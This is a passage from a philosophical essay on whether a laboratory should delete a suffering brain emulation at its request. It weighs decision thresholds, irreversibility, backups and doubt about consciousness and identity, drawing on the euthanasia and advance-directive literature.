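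In Pindyck's main example, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis shows a net gain of $0.5 billion from acting at once. But acting now gives up $1.330 billion that waiting would be expected to save, and it avoids only $1.243 billion of expected damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. He then supposes that the pollutant clears at 1% a year instead of 2%. The expected damage avoided by acting now rises to $1.492 billion, and acting at once becomes better by $162 million. The answer changes because the pollution has become harder to reverse, while the $2 billion is the same as before.

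Deletion is like the $2 billion and the emulation's distress is like the pollution, except that pollution goes on doing harm for years, while suffering that has ended does no further harm unless it leaves lasting damage. *s* already counts the suffering itself in full, so adding a premium because it can't be undone would be double counting, as it would be for deletion. But *s* doesn't include lasting damage. If the distress of one review period traumatised the emulation or made the fault harder to repair, and this took 40 points off the good future, waiting would score 25 and the threshold would fall from 95% to about 92%.

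Pindyck also finds that waiting becomes more attractive as uncertainty grows. When he widens the range of possible harm from the pollutant but keeps the average the same, waiting becomes better by $506 million, and it stays better even if the pollutant clears slowly. The good news principle applies here too, because the government can still act if the news is bad. This finding gives some support for waiting when a laboratory has very little idea how an emulation's life will go, but only if the laboratory expects to learn more.

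Irreversibility favours delay, but the laboratory has to work out how much in each case. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy when he writes that we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

### Pausing

A laboratory can stop an emulation and keep its file, which no hospital can do for a conscious patient in pain. Pausing brings *s* close to zero, so in the example with one review it would beat deletion at almost any level of confidence. Some people hope for something similar for biological brains. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, describes terminal patients who have their brains chemically fixed and stored at −130°C as "electing to 'hit-pause'", and *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* argues that objections to euthanasia should not apply to causing a terminal patient's death in the hope of extending the patient's life later. But those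 patients want to come back, whereas the emulation asked for an end, and a pause leaves it liable to wake in the same distress, under the control of people it has never met. A pause may also slow the learning that justifies it. As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. Engineers can study a stored file or learn from other emulations, but they can't see whether this one's distress would fade. If the emulation wants the pain to stop, a pause does that at once with little harm to it, but if it wants never to run again, a pause refuses its request.

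### Copies that survive deletion

A backup seems to remove the problem by making deletion reversible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds roughly this view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, but that if other copies exist, deleting one "seems at worst like property damage", because someone can restore it.

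Unusually, Aaronson sets aside the question of inner consciousness and objects that deleting the last copy deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Because this objection doesn't consider suffering, a laboratory can't use it to decide how much distress would justify deletion. He also allows that owners may perhaps destroy what is theirs, but he doesn't settle whether the emulation or the laboratory is the owner. If the emulation owns its own mind, its request might fall under this exception. If the laboratory owns the file, the exception would seem to let it delete the last copy even if the emulation hasn't asked.

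Backups also make intermediate losses possible. In the interview with Live Science, Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. If the distress began some time after the emulation first ran, the laboratory could restore a version from before it started. The emulation would lose the months since then, along with whatever is lost if the restored version is not the same person. But if the fault came from the scan, every backup contains it. It is also somewhat evasive to replace an emulation that asks for deletion with an earlier version that has not yet considered it.

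The larger difficulty is that anyone who has the file can run it. Burri describes someone who has fallen in love with their best friend's partner and expects to betray the friend, which they believe would blight their whole life. Being able to die later does not protect this person, because dying would not undo the betrayal. Copying poses a similar problem for the laboratory's plan to wait and then delete if necessary, because deleting its own copy would not remove a copy that somebody else has taken.

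Suppose the laboratory deletes the running emulation but keeps one backup in case a cure turns up. If a cure is worth 100 points and a lifetime of suffering is worth minus 200, the backup is worth keeping only if a cure is more than twice as likely as someone misusing the file to put the emulation through a lifetime of distress. With a 10% chance of a cure and a 6% chance of misuse, the laboratory should erase the backup. Someone who misuses the file may also run many copies at once. With 50 copies in distress, a 0.1% chance of misuse would cancel out a 10% chance of a single cure.

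MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it is easy to "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy. They write that we might therefore consider a legal right to exit certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. They offer this as one example of a protection that human law has never needed, and say that almost nobody has tried to think such protections through.

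The laboratory could honour such a right in two ways. It could keep the file under a ban on running it, which preserves the chance of a cure, but the emulation would have to trust that no later government or owner will lift the ban and that no thief will ignore it. Or the laboratory could erase every copy. This is the only option that does not depend on other people keeping a promise, but it is as irreversible as any human death, and if the decision was a mistake, the emulation loses the whole of *D*.

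## Moral arguments about which error is worse

The threshold formula needs values for *D* and *S*, and philosophers disagree about both. Some hold that death does not harm the one who dies, and others hold that no later happiness can make up for agony. Lawyers have argued over a similar comparison since the 1950s in debating whether doctors may kill dying patients who ask them to.

### Mistakes under a euthanasia law

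In a 1957 book, the British legal scholar Glanville Williams proposed letting doctors end the lives of incurable patients who were in severe pain and asked to die. Kamisar opposed the proposal in *Some Non-Religious Views against Proposed Mercy-Killing Legislation* (1958), but did not claim that euthanasia is always wrong. Cantor reports in *On Kamisar, killing, and the future of physician-assisted death* that Kamisar said he would "hate to have to argue" the moral case against euthanasia for a patient who was beyond cure, suffered intolerably and had a fixed and considered wish to die.

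He objected that a law would reach other patients too. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose, patients can be unable to judge carefully because of pain or narcotics, and exhausted relatives may press them to agree. He also expected a law for willing patients to lead to the killing of people who had not asked. The argument therefore depends on two premises: that a permissive law would kill some people who should have lived, and that these deaths would be worse than the suffering a ban leaves unrelieved.

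Mistakes are even more likely with emulations, because nobody has experience diagnosing them. Pressure is likely too, since the laboratory pays for the computers and may be the emulation's only social contact. Even the slide towards deletion without a request is easy to imagine, because deleting emulations saves money.

It is much less clear that these mistakes would outweigh the relief. Kamisar thought the need for euthanasia depended on how well doctors could ease pain by other means. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (1998), he cites an estimate by the doctors Timothy Quill and Robert Brody that acceptable pain relief is possible for about 98% of dying patients. There is no such estimate for emulations. If engineers can reduce the distress without damaging anything else, few emulations will need deletion. If they can't, the need may be greater than in medicine, because a dying patient's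 pain ends at death, while an emulation's might go on for centuries.

In a rejoinder published the same year, Williams argued that difficulties in applying a law are not a conclusive objection if the law does good, and that he meant his proposal for patients whose consent was clear. In his view, the best proof of consent is a wish that the patient states before the pain begins and repeats during it. An emulation that has suffered since it was first switched on cannot provide that proof. The donor might have left instructions, but they count as the emulation's own earlier wish only if the donor and the emulation are the same person.

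*Voluntary Active Euthanasia and Liberty*, a book chapter that opposes legalisation, concedes part of Williams's case by arguing that the risk of misdiagnosis is mainly a reason for patients to think twice. A patient who knows that the diagnosis could be wrong may accept that risk to avoid what seems a greater evil. The chapter adds that doctors are unlikely to dwell on their own fallibility when they explain the choice, and the same is probably true of engineers. If engineers do explain that they could be wrong, and the emulation still asks for deletion, it is asking with the knowledge that an unexpected cure is possible. But only an emulation of sound mind can accept the risk of error, so this reply does not resolve the doubt about consent.

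In *Overlooking the Merits of the Individual Case* (1991), Joel Feinberg argued that opponents of legalising euthanasia assume that letting someone die by mistake is always worse than keeping someone alive by mistake. He held that neither mistake is always worse. His examples are a terminal patient who faces a full year of intolerable pain and a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who shows no sign of awareness. He also denied that legalisation must produce more mistaken deaths than mistaken refusals, and insisted that the number of mistakes of each kind matters.

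His denial of a fixed ranking holds for emulations. An emulation with a few tolerable months left would lose less by being wrongly deleted than another would by being wrongly kept running through a year of agony. The point about numbers also applies, though nobody knows what the numbers would be. Suppose that, over 100 requests, a permissive rule would cause 5 wrongful deletions and prevent 60 wrongful continuations. A ban would be better only if a wrongful deletion were on average more than 12 times as bad as a wrongful continuation, which someone might believe but would have to argue for.

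Kamisar quotes the bioethicist John Arras, who observed that the people left in agony by a ban on assisted suicide appear on talk shows, while those who die needlessly under a permissive law stay hidden. Arras imagined one such hidden victim, a depressed man of eighty who would have had another good year with proper treatment. With emulations, both groups may be hidden, because the laboratory can decide who hears an emulation's complaints.

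Some of the needless deaths would result from other people's refusal to help. Kamisar describes a 69-year-old Michigan woman who considered suicide because of pelvic pain while Medicare, a public insurer, refused to pay for a morphine pump. After a newspaper publicised her situation, Medicare relented, and she said she could get out and socialise. A laboratory that could pay for more repair work but offers an emulation only deletion or more distress is giving it an unfairly narrow choice. Yet if the laboratory will never pay for that work, refusing deletion only adds to the harm.

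Kamisar's later article also borrows the philosopher David Velleman's argument that having the option of dying takes away the chance of "staying alive by default". Once patients may choose death, others can ask them to justify living. An emulation that is expensive to run would be especially vulnerable to such demands. But this is mainly an objection to *offering* deletion, and it applies less to an emulation that has already asked for deletion several times, since that emulation raised the question itself.

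### What a deleted emulation loses

Thomas Nagel defended the deprivation account in his 1970 essay "Death", arguing that death is bad for people because it takes a good life from them. *D* measures that loss. Nagel also thought that experience is a substantial good in itself, which can make a life worth living even when it contains more bad than good. If he is right, a distressed emulation gets some good from each day it runs, which raises *D* and lowers *S*. Severe enough pain could still outweigh that good.

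In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan gives less weight to the loss of good years when the victim has only weak ties to the future self who would have enjoyed them. These ties include memories, intentions and character traits that persist over time. He calls what remains after the discount a time-relative interest. This discount explains why death can seem a smaller misfortune for a newborn than for a twenty-year-old, although the newborn loses more years.

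For an emulation with a damaged memory, the size of this discount depends on the kind of damage and on what the repair would change. An emulation that has forgotten the donor's childhood may still be able to form new memories, and then its interest in recovering is almost undiminished. The discount is large if it cannot form new memories, or if the repair would change its character so much that the recovered emulation would have little in common with the one now asking for deletion.

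Suppose *D* is 100 and *S* is 50, so the threshold is 67%. If the repair would leave only 40% of the normal ties, *D* falls to 40 and the threshold to 44%. *S* stays about the same if the emulation is already in distress, but distress that would begin only after the repair would get the same discount as the good years.

Many people will object that this discount makes killing someone with dementia less serious. McMahan avoids much of this objection by holding that the wrongness of killing a person depends on the respect owed equally to all persons, not on how much each would lose. If the emulation is a person in his sense, the discount reduces what it would lose by deletion but does not make deleting it without its consent permissible.

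Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist, and once it comes we no longer do. Leaving aside the loss to other people, *D* and the threshold would then both be zero. It would follow that the laboratory should delete the emulation if there was any chance that it would otherwise suffer, even if it was happy now and its life might only one day turn bad.

Nagel replies that things can be bad for people who never experience them as bad. Friends who betray someone behind his back harm him even if he never finds out. Most people find this more convincing than the claim that painlessly killing a happy adult does the victim no harm. The Epicurean view would also need considerable support to change the laboratory's decision. If *D* is 90 and *S* is 10, a laboratory that gives the view a 10% chance of being right might cut *D* to 81, which would lower the threshold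 only from 90% to 89%.

### How much suffering counts

The size of *S* depends partly on whether suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that it does. On his view, it would be wrong to torture one person for life in order to give many people lifelong bliss. Magnus Vinding goes further in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), arguing that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

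These two claims affect the threshold very differently. If *D* is 90 and *S* is 10, counting suffering five times as heavily raises *S* to 50 and lowers the threshold from 90% to 64%. If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, the threshold drops to almost zero whenever the emulation might be suffering that badly, and even a strong chance of recovery would not justify refusing the request.

Doctors already accept that relief can matter more than life in some cases. Frances Kamm, writing in Boston Review, considers a terminally ill patient whose pain only morphine can control, but the morphine will certainly hasten death. She argues that a doctor may give it if the patient consents, because relief is the greater good and loss of life the lesser evil. She ranks them this way because the patient's life would end soon anyway and is not of very good quality. An emulation that might recover has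 much more to lose, so her example supports deletion only if the emulation's prospects are poor.

Mayerfeld's example also differs from the emulation's situation because one person has the pain while others have the bliss. The emulation might itself enjoy the years after its recovery, and people often accept pain for the sake of their own later lives, as when they agree to chemotherapy. This weakens the case for giving suffering extra weight here. But if the repair would change the emulation drastically, then on McMahan's view the sufferer and the beneficiary are more like two different people, and Mayerfeld's example becomes more relevant.

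Defenders of the stronger view can reply that people in the worst agony would refuse to go on for any later reward, which is probably true. But someone who recovers may be just as sure that going on was worth it. Neither judgement seems to deserve automatic priority, because people in agony can barely imagine a good future and those who reach one can barely recall the agony.

The stronger view also needs a line between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't. If the line is sharp, a moment of pain just above it matters more than any amount of happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh years of slightly milder pain. And because any emulation might one day suffer extreme agony, the view seems to imply that even happy emulations that want to live should be deleted. Its supporters can add a rule against killing, but they must then say whether a request for deletion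 lifts the rule. The laboratory has good reason to give intense suffering extra weight, but much less reason to give it absolute priority.

### When the life ahead may have no end

Bradley and Saad think an emulation might live for a very long time, which can increase both *D* and *S* but need not change the threshold.

Let *g* be the value of a good subjective year, *b* the badness of a bad one and *T* the number of years ahead. If the emulation's life would last equally long whether it went well or badly, then *D* = *gT* and *S* = *bT*. The threshold is

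*gT*/(*gT* + *bT*) = *g*/(*g* + *b*),

so the length cancels out. The table supposes that a good year is worth 1 point and a bad year costs 2.

| Years ahead | *D* | *S* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good or 10 bad | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 1,000 good or 1,000 bad | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 good or 10 bad | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 10 good or 1,000 bad | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The length of an emulation's life is therefore a reason to refuse deletion only if a good life would last longer than a bad one. That may be true if the laboratory can be trusted to stop a life that goes badly, but it may be false if nobody will pay to run a healthy emulation for centuries while a suffering one remains useful to its owner. In Bradley and Saad's story, the emulation Emma goes through the equivalent of about another million years of biological processing after she first plausibly has emotions and before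 she can think coherently, because the company wants a working product.

If both futures were endless, *D* and *S* would both be infinite and the formula would give no answer. But computers fail and companies close. If such events have a 1% chance of ending the emulation in each subjective year, it can expect about 100 more years. A small chance of a vastly longer life can still dominate the calculation, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years adds 1,000 expected years. But a laboratory that adds those years to *D* must also estimate how likely the emulation would be to spend them in agony.

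McMahan's discount is one way to keep the numbers finite. If the emulation's ties to its future weaken by 2% with each subjective year, the weights of all future years never add up to more than 50, however long it lives. An endless life, good or bad, would then count as much as 50 years at full weight. The steady rate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, an endless life does not make *D* overwhelming.

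### The constraint against killing

Many people believe in a constraint against killing, which forbids killing an innocent person even when the outcome would be better. They would not settle the matter by comparing how bad the two errors are. If the constraint protects emulations, the laboratory is not permitted to delete one just because *S* is larger than *D*, although a sincere request from the emulation might make deletion permissible.

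Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, sets out three views of the right to life. On the paternalist view, it resembles a child's right to schooling, which the child is not free to decline. Paternalists hold that life always benefits the one who lives it, so anyone who wants to give it up must not know what is good for them. An emulation's request to be deleted would therefore change nothing. This view is weak because it is hard to believe that life benefits an emulation in agony that nobody can relieve.

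Feinberg attributes a second view to Thomas Jefferson and the other American founders, and finds it coherent and reasonably plausible. On this view, the right to life leaves people free to live or die as they choose, within the limits of other people's rights. Someone who asks to die waives the right, which releases at least one other person from the duty not to kill them. Others may interfere long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary, but may not block a voluntary choice because they think it unwise. The laboratory could delay deletion to test the emulation's state of mind, but could not refuse a voluntary request on the ground that *D* is large.

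Feinberg contrasts this kind of waiver, which can be withdrawn at any time, with a contract that gives someone else a permanent right to kill the signer at will. His third view would allow even the contract if the choice were fully voluntary, though he doubts that anyone could reliably establish that it was. If a donor signed a form before the scan letting the laboratory delete the emulation at its convenience, the form would be much more like the contract than the waiver. A valid request has to come from the emulation, which must remain able to withdraw it. The laboratory should therefore ask again just before deletion. It should not pause the emulation for months and then erase it, because a paused emulation cannot change its mind.

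Velleman, in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, is more sceptical. He finds two principles behind the supposed right to end one's life, that people may shorten their lives to make them better on the whole and that we should normally defer to people's judgement of their own good. He rejects the first because he thinks nobody may trade a person's dignity for benefits, even benefits to that person. On this view, the emulation could be right that *S* exceeds *D* and still be wrong to ask for deletion on that ground.

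Velleman allows that death may be justified when someone can no longer keep both life and dignity. An emulation whose pain was destroying its ability to think might meet this condition. But that damage would also make its request poor evidence of a considered choice, so consent is least likely to be valid in the case where Velleman would most readily accept deletion.

Deleting an emulation too confused to consent might be justified in another way. Feinberg borrows Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture infringes the owner's rights, but is surely justified. Deleting a confused emulation in extreme agony might similarly infringe its right to life without violating it. But a life is far more important than furniture, so the laboratory would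 need a much stronger justification than the hiker.

### Being made to go on

A laboratory that refuses to delete an emulation, and does not at least pause it, is forcing it to continue rather than merely declining to help. The emulation may have no way to end its own life, and it goes on suffering only because the laboratory keeps running the program. A patient who cannot obtain a lethal injection, by contrast, can often still refuse treatment or food. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that respecting people's autonomy does not necessarily mean giving them more decisions to make or the means to carry them out. His argument is therefore more persuasive for patients than for emulations.

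Dax Cowart's case suggests that keeping someone alive against their will can be wrong even when their later life goes well. Cowart, a Texan, was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treatment and let him die, but they continued over his protests for more than a year. He lost his sight, became a lawyer and later said that he was happy, but he still maintained that the doctors had wronged him by overriding his refusal.

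If an emulation recovered and made the same complaint, the laboratory could point to the good life it had saved, but that would not answer the complaint. A good outcome does not excuse a reckless deletion either. Bradley and Saad assume that taking an undue moral risk can wrong someone even if no harm results, so a laboratory that deletes an emulation on weak evidence may wrong it even if the emulation's life would only have got worse.

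## Doubt about whether the emulation is conscious or is the donor

The threshold formula has so far assumed that the emulation feels its distress. If it feels nothing, deletion takes no good years from anyone and continuation hurts no one. On the simplest assumptions, doubt about whether it feels anything therefore favors neither deletion nor continuation. It would then be a mistake for an engineer to favor deletion because there is little point in running a program that only acts out pain, or for a relative of the donor to favor continuation because there may be no agony to end.

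### Why the doubt cancels

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences that feel like something to whoever has them. Let *c* be the probability that the emulation has it. The earlier formula included this doubt in *q*, so *q* now means only the probability that granting the request is right *if* the emulation is conscious.

Suppose that nothing can harm an emulation that isn't conscious. Deleting then costs *D* only if the emulation is conscious and should have lived, so the expected cost is *c*(1 − *q*)*D*. Continuing has an expected cost of *cqS* for the same reason. Deletion is better when

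*cqS* > *c*(1 − *q*)*D*,

and dividing both sides by *c* gives back the original rule. The threshold is still *D*/(*D* + *S*), whether *c* is 90% or 1%. Two engineers who disagree only about whether the emulation feels anything should therefore give the same answer to its request, as long as neither of them puts *c* at exactly zero.

The cancellation is no longer exact if something is at stake even when the emulation feels nothing. Let *K* be the net cost of keeping an emulation that feels nothing. *K* is positive if the computers and staff would be better employed elsewhere. It is negative if the emulation is worth keeping anyway, perhaps as the best surviving record of the donor's memories. The laboratory should delete when

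*c*[*qS* − (1 − *q*)*D*] + (1 − *c*)*K* > 0.

If *D* is 100, *S* is 200 and *q* is 0.5, the square bracket is 50 points in favour of deletion. With *K* at zero, deletion is better at any *c* above zero. With *K* at −10, it is better only when *c* is more than one sixth. The table also includes a case where *q* is 0.3, which makes the bracket −10, so a conscious emulation should be kept.

| | *K* = −10 (worth keeping as a record) | *K* = 0 | *K* = 10 (a drain on resources) |
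|---|---|---|---|
| ***q* = 0.5** | Delete if *c* is above 17% | Delete | Delete |
| ***q* = 0.3** | Keep | Keep | Delete if *c* is below 50% |

The bottom right-hand cell is the most open to abuse. The laboratory should keep the emulation if it is conscious, but a laboratory that doubts it is conscious and pays for its electricity can justify deletion by the money it saves, which gives the laboratory a motive to set *c* low. The figures in the table also make *K* look more important than it probably is. If *D* and *S* were a hundred times larger and *K* stayed the same, the 17% would fall to 0.2% and the 50% to about 1%. Most people who think a conscious emulation matters as much as a human being would put the stakes at least that far apart. The laboratory can also reduce *K* by writing down what the emulation remembers before deciding, since a transcript preserves part of the record and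 cannot suffer.

### Suffering without enjoyment, and a will without feeling

The cancellation works only if the same probability applies to both errors. But *S* depends on whether the emulation can suffer, and *D* depends on whether it could enjoy the life it would lose. A damaged emulation might be capable of only one of these.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the emulation can suffer, but only a 30% chance that it could ever enjoy anything. *D* then counts for 30 instead of 100 and *S* for 120 instead of 200, so the threshold falls from 33% to 20%. If the probabilities are reversed, because the emulation may be acting out pain it doesn't feel, the threshold rises to 50%.

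Nobody knows which kind of damage is more likely. The emulation's complaints show only that its machinery for expressing distress works. *D* concerns the emulation as it would be after repair, and a repair that restored the missing mood chemistry would presumably bring back pleasure as well as relief. The two probabilities would then be closer. The gap between them matters most when engineers expect to keep running the emulation without ever restoring its capacity for pleasure.

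On a related view, feelings make a being's welfare matter, but a strong claim against being killed also requires the ability to use what it perceives to reason and plan. This would lower *D* and leave *S* unchanged for a very confused emulation. But an emulation that follows a conversation already shows those abilities, and the doubt is about whether it also has feelings. *Playing Brains*, which discusses neurons grown in a dish, notes a broader scepticism, on which phenomenal consciousness alone gives a being no strong claim against being killed *or* harmed. If that scepticism discounts both errors equally, it cancels out, as *c* does.

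The other exception arises if a will can matter morally without any feeling behind it. *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* describes Hawkins's proposal, made about brain-injured patients, that life can be good for someone who can care about things. Caring in this sense requires the ability to pick something out, keep track of it and recognise it later, along with certain emotional dispositions towards it, but not advanced thought. An unfeeling emulation could probably track and recognise things. It is harder to say whether it could have an emotional disposition, which depends on whether such a disposition is just a pattern of behaviour.

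If an unfeeling emulation's will does count, overriding it adds to *K*. An emulation worth 10 points as a record might have a wish worth 15, which would raise *K* from −10 to 5 and remove the requirement that *c* exceed one sixth. But the same view counts against deletion if a fault produced the wish and the emulation's other aims all favour continuing, because deletion would defeat those aims. On this view, then, doubt about the request matters even if the emulation feels nothing, so the view does not reliably favour deletion. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, found that most doubted that computer systems could have welfare without experience. Caviola and Saad caution that the answers made little use of the existing arguments on the other side.

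### Why awareness can be a reason to let a patient die

Doctors face a similar doubt about patients in a vegetative state, who appear awake but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Researchers asked some of these patients to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of a house while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Two showed activity like that of healthy people imagining the same things. Many commentators took such findings as a reason to keep these patients alive.

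Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, argue that signs of awareness on a brain scan may give more reason to let a patient die. Continued treatment can't hurt someone who feels nothing, but a patient with some awareness may be in pain and unable to tell anyone. A patient who is fully aware but unable to move or speak may be worse off than a prisoner in the harshest solitary confinement. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who both worked on the paper, argued elsewhere that year that the reasons against preserving life might even be stronger when a patient keeps significant mental abilities.

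The paper also lists reasons on the other side. Conscious patients may enjoy their families' company, signs of awareness may predict recovery, and a scanner might one day let patients say what they want. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics adds that a minimally conscious life may be considerably better than these writers fear.

This fits the cancellation argument. Evidence of awareness raises *c*, which makes both errors worse and favours neither option. Whatever else the evidence reveals can change the decision. Brain activity that predicts recovery lowers *q*, and a clear message asking to die raises it. Wilkinson and colleagues also count something like *K*, the needs of other patients who could benefit more from the same care.

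Brain scans that suggest consciousness in vegetative patients do not provide the same evidence for emulations. The patients showed no behaviour, but the scans impressed people because the patients' human brains were doing what conscious brains do. An emulation talks fluently but has no brain, and if it shows the same pattern, that is only because engineers built it to. Even for the patients, critics replied that the response might be automatic, since people under anaesthesia also process language.

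*Sims and Vulnerability* describes a more basic worry from Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might depend on how real neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation that reproduced only the pattern of firing would feel nothing, however closely it matched the donor. More accurate copying at the same level of detail would not help settle the question.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should take proportionate precautions whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being has good or bad feelings, even without proof. Caviola and Saad cite him for the view that rules about sentient artificial systems should be in place before the systems exist. Birch's argument is a sound reason not to ignore the emulation just because *c* is low. But precaution can support deleting the emulation to end its distress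 or keeping it to avoid a needless death. Birch recommends that doctors treat unresponsive patients as possibly having feelings without drawing conclusions about their prognosis.

Precaution does favour measures that help a great deal if the emulation is conscious and waste little if it isn't. The laboratory could run the emulation more slowly, pause it if it agrees, or try adjustments meant to reduce its distress. It could do all of this even at a *c* of 5%, without first deciding whether deletion is right.

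### Searle's wager

Doubt about consciousness does favor one side of a different decision, the donor's choice of whether to undergo a scan that destroys the brain. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, calls his argument about this choice Searle's wager, after John Searle's case against thinking computers. Searle imagined himself in a room, using an English rule book to answer Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside would think that someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would understand none of it. He concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, understands nothing either.

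Agar argues that uploading is a novel way of committing suicide if Searle is right, whereas if the inventor Ray Kurzweil is right, the upload wakes up with a longer life and a far better mind. Someone who refuses to upload lives on either way. Agar also thinks the benefit of uploading is smaller than it looks, because by the time it is possible, medicine will probably offer very long and healthy biological lives that give people most of what they want.

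Suppose that staying biological is worth 100 points, a successful upload is worth 110 and death is worth nothing. If *c* is the donor's confidence that the upload will succeed, uploading is worth 110*c*, so the donor should refuse unless *c* is above 91%. Someone who is 80% sure that computers can think, Agar's example, should refuse. A dying donor whose remaining life is worth only 5 points should accept if *c* is above about 5%. Agar also allows that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill.

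Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects to an earlier version of Agar's argument, which held that any non-zero chance that uploading means death makes uploading irrational. By that standard, too many ordinary actions would be irrational. A commentary on the exchange, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of crossing the road. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

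*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) reports that Agar conceded in reply that the size of the risk matters. He then argued from epistemic modesty that the risk should be taken seriously, because when people with equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should allow that they may be right. He also asked whether you would stake your life on your favourite philosophical doctrine for a small sum of money. The post objects that this question merely restates the wager, which seems fair. The appeal to modesty is the better argument. It supports keeping *c* well below certainty but does not give it a specific value.

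The wager works because one of the donor's options, refusing to be scanned, has the same value whether or not computers can be conscious. The emulation has no such option, because its brain is gone and *c* multiplies both what it could lose and what it could suffer. Someone persuaded by Agar could therefore refuse to be scanned and still accept the cancellation argument for an emulation that already exists. The wager applies to the emulation only if the money spent on it could help people who are certainly conscious, in which case it enters through *K*.

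Agar's discussion also shows that the emulation's own testimony is weak evidence about *c*. Uploads would insist, perhaps sincerely, that they were conscious, but Searle expects exactly the same from an unfeeling copy. The plea for deletion is much better evidence for *q*, because if there is any feeling behind it, that feeling is probably bad.

He also speculates that consciousness might be impossible above a certain speed, because the fastest things the brain does, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, happen outside awareness. If so, running an emulation fast enough would end its suffering instead of multiplying it. But speeding up a whole emulation does not change how fast its processes run relative to one another, so the comparison with the brain's fast processes is weak, and a laboratory would be reckless to rely on it.

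### Three readings of who the emulation is

Pain is bad whoever feels it, so doubt about identity affects *S* much less than doubt about consciousness does. Doubt about identity mostly affects what deletion takes away and who has the authority to ask for it.

| Reading | What deletion destroys | What continuation inflicts | Whose consent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor survives | The rest of the donor's life | Distress on the donor, who may have agreed to the risk | The donor's, which is also the emulation's |
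| A new person has the donor's memories | The future of someone who has only just begun to exist | Distress on someone who never agreed to any of this | The emulation's alone |
| A fragment of a person | Whatever future repair could give it, and part of the donor's record | Distress it may not understand | Probably nobody's, so a guardian decides |

Deletion may be about as bad for the emulation if it is a new person as if it is the donor, although people often assume it is much worse for the donor. *D* measures the good years ahead, and a new person would lose as many of those as the donor would. The fragment is the exception because it may have no good years to lose unless it can be repaired. If repair would have to supply most of a mind, the fragment would be only weakly connected to the repaired person, which reduces *D* further.

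Suppose that *S* is 50 and that *D* is 100 for either the donor or a new person but 25 for a fragment. If the donor reading has a probability of 50%, the new-person reading 30% and the fragment reading 20%, the average *D* is 85. With the same *q* on each reading, the threshold is 63%, compared with 67% for someone who is sure that the emulation is the donor. Further debate about identity would not change the threshold much unless philosophers came to think that damaged emulations are usually fragments.

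Whether the emulation is the donor also affects whether it consented to its situation. *Sims and Vulnerability* points out that emulations would depend on other people for their survival, and that nobody can ask an emulation beforehand whether it accepts this. Airline passengers also depend on others for their survival, but they choose to. If the emulation is the donor, it is a little like such a passenger, because it agreed to the scan and its risks. If it is a new person, the laboratory put it in this position without asking and is now refusing its request to be deleted. Overriding a sound request is then a more serious wrong, which is a reason to raise *S*.

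The emulation's own opinion about who it is will not settle the question, because the scan copies that opinion from the donor. One respondent in a survey of people who work on preserving bodies for future revival observed that a faithful copy of an enthusiast for emulation would remain enthusiastic. A copy of someone who thought emulation was death might be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. Its distress might then come from a belief, and adjusting the model's neurons would not count as a repair.

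### Whether the donor's instructions bind the emulation

Before the scan, the donor may have signed a form asking the laboratory to delete any emulation that turns out damaged, or to keep one running regardless of what the emulation says. Families of people with dementia know this problem from advance directives, which patients write while competent, to be followed once they no longer are.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment once she was demented. He distinguished her experiential interests in enjoying her days from her critical interests in living a life she judged good as a whole. He concluded that the directive deserves respect even though she is happy, because she can no longer form views about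 her life as a whole and so her earlier views still stand.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that people who sign such forms cannot know what dementia will be like for them, and that many don't care much about giving their lives a coherent story. A patient who has changed profoundly may no longer share the concerns of the person who signed, or may not even be the same person. She thought doctors should give the patient's present welfare more weight than the old form.

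Margo's past self wanted her to die, but her present self is content. The positions are reversed for an emulation in agony whose donor ordered the laboratory to keep it running, so each view supports the opposite outcome. If the emulation is the donor and has lost the capacity to decide, Dworkin's reasoning supports continuing, because that was the donor's considered view. Dresser's supports deletion if nothing else will relieve the distress. Her point about ignorance is also stronger here than it was for Margo. Someone signing a form about dementia may have watched a parent go through it, but the donor of an early emulation can't have met anyone who has been an emulation.

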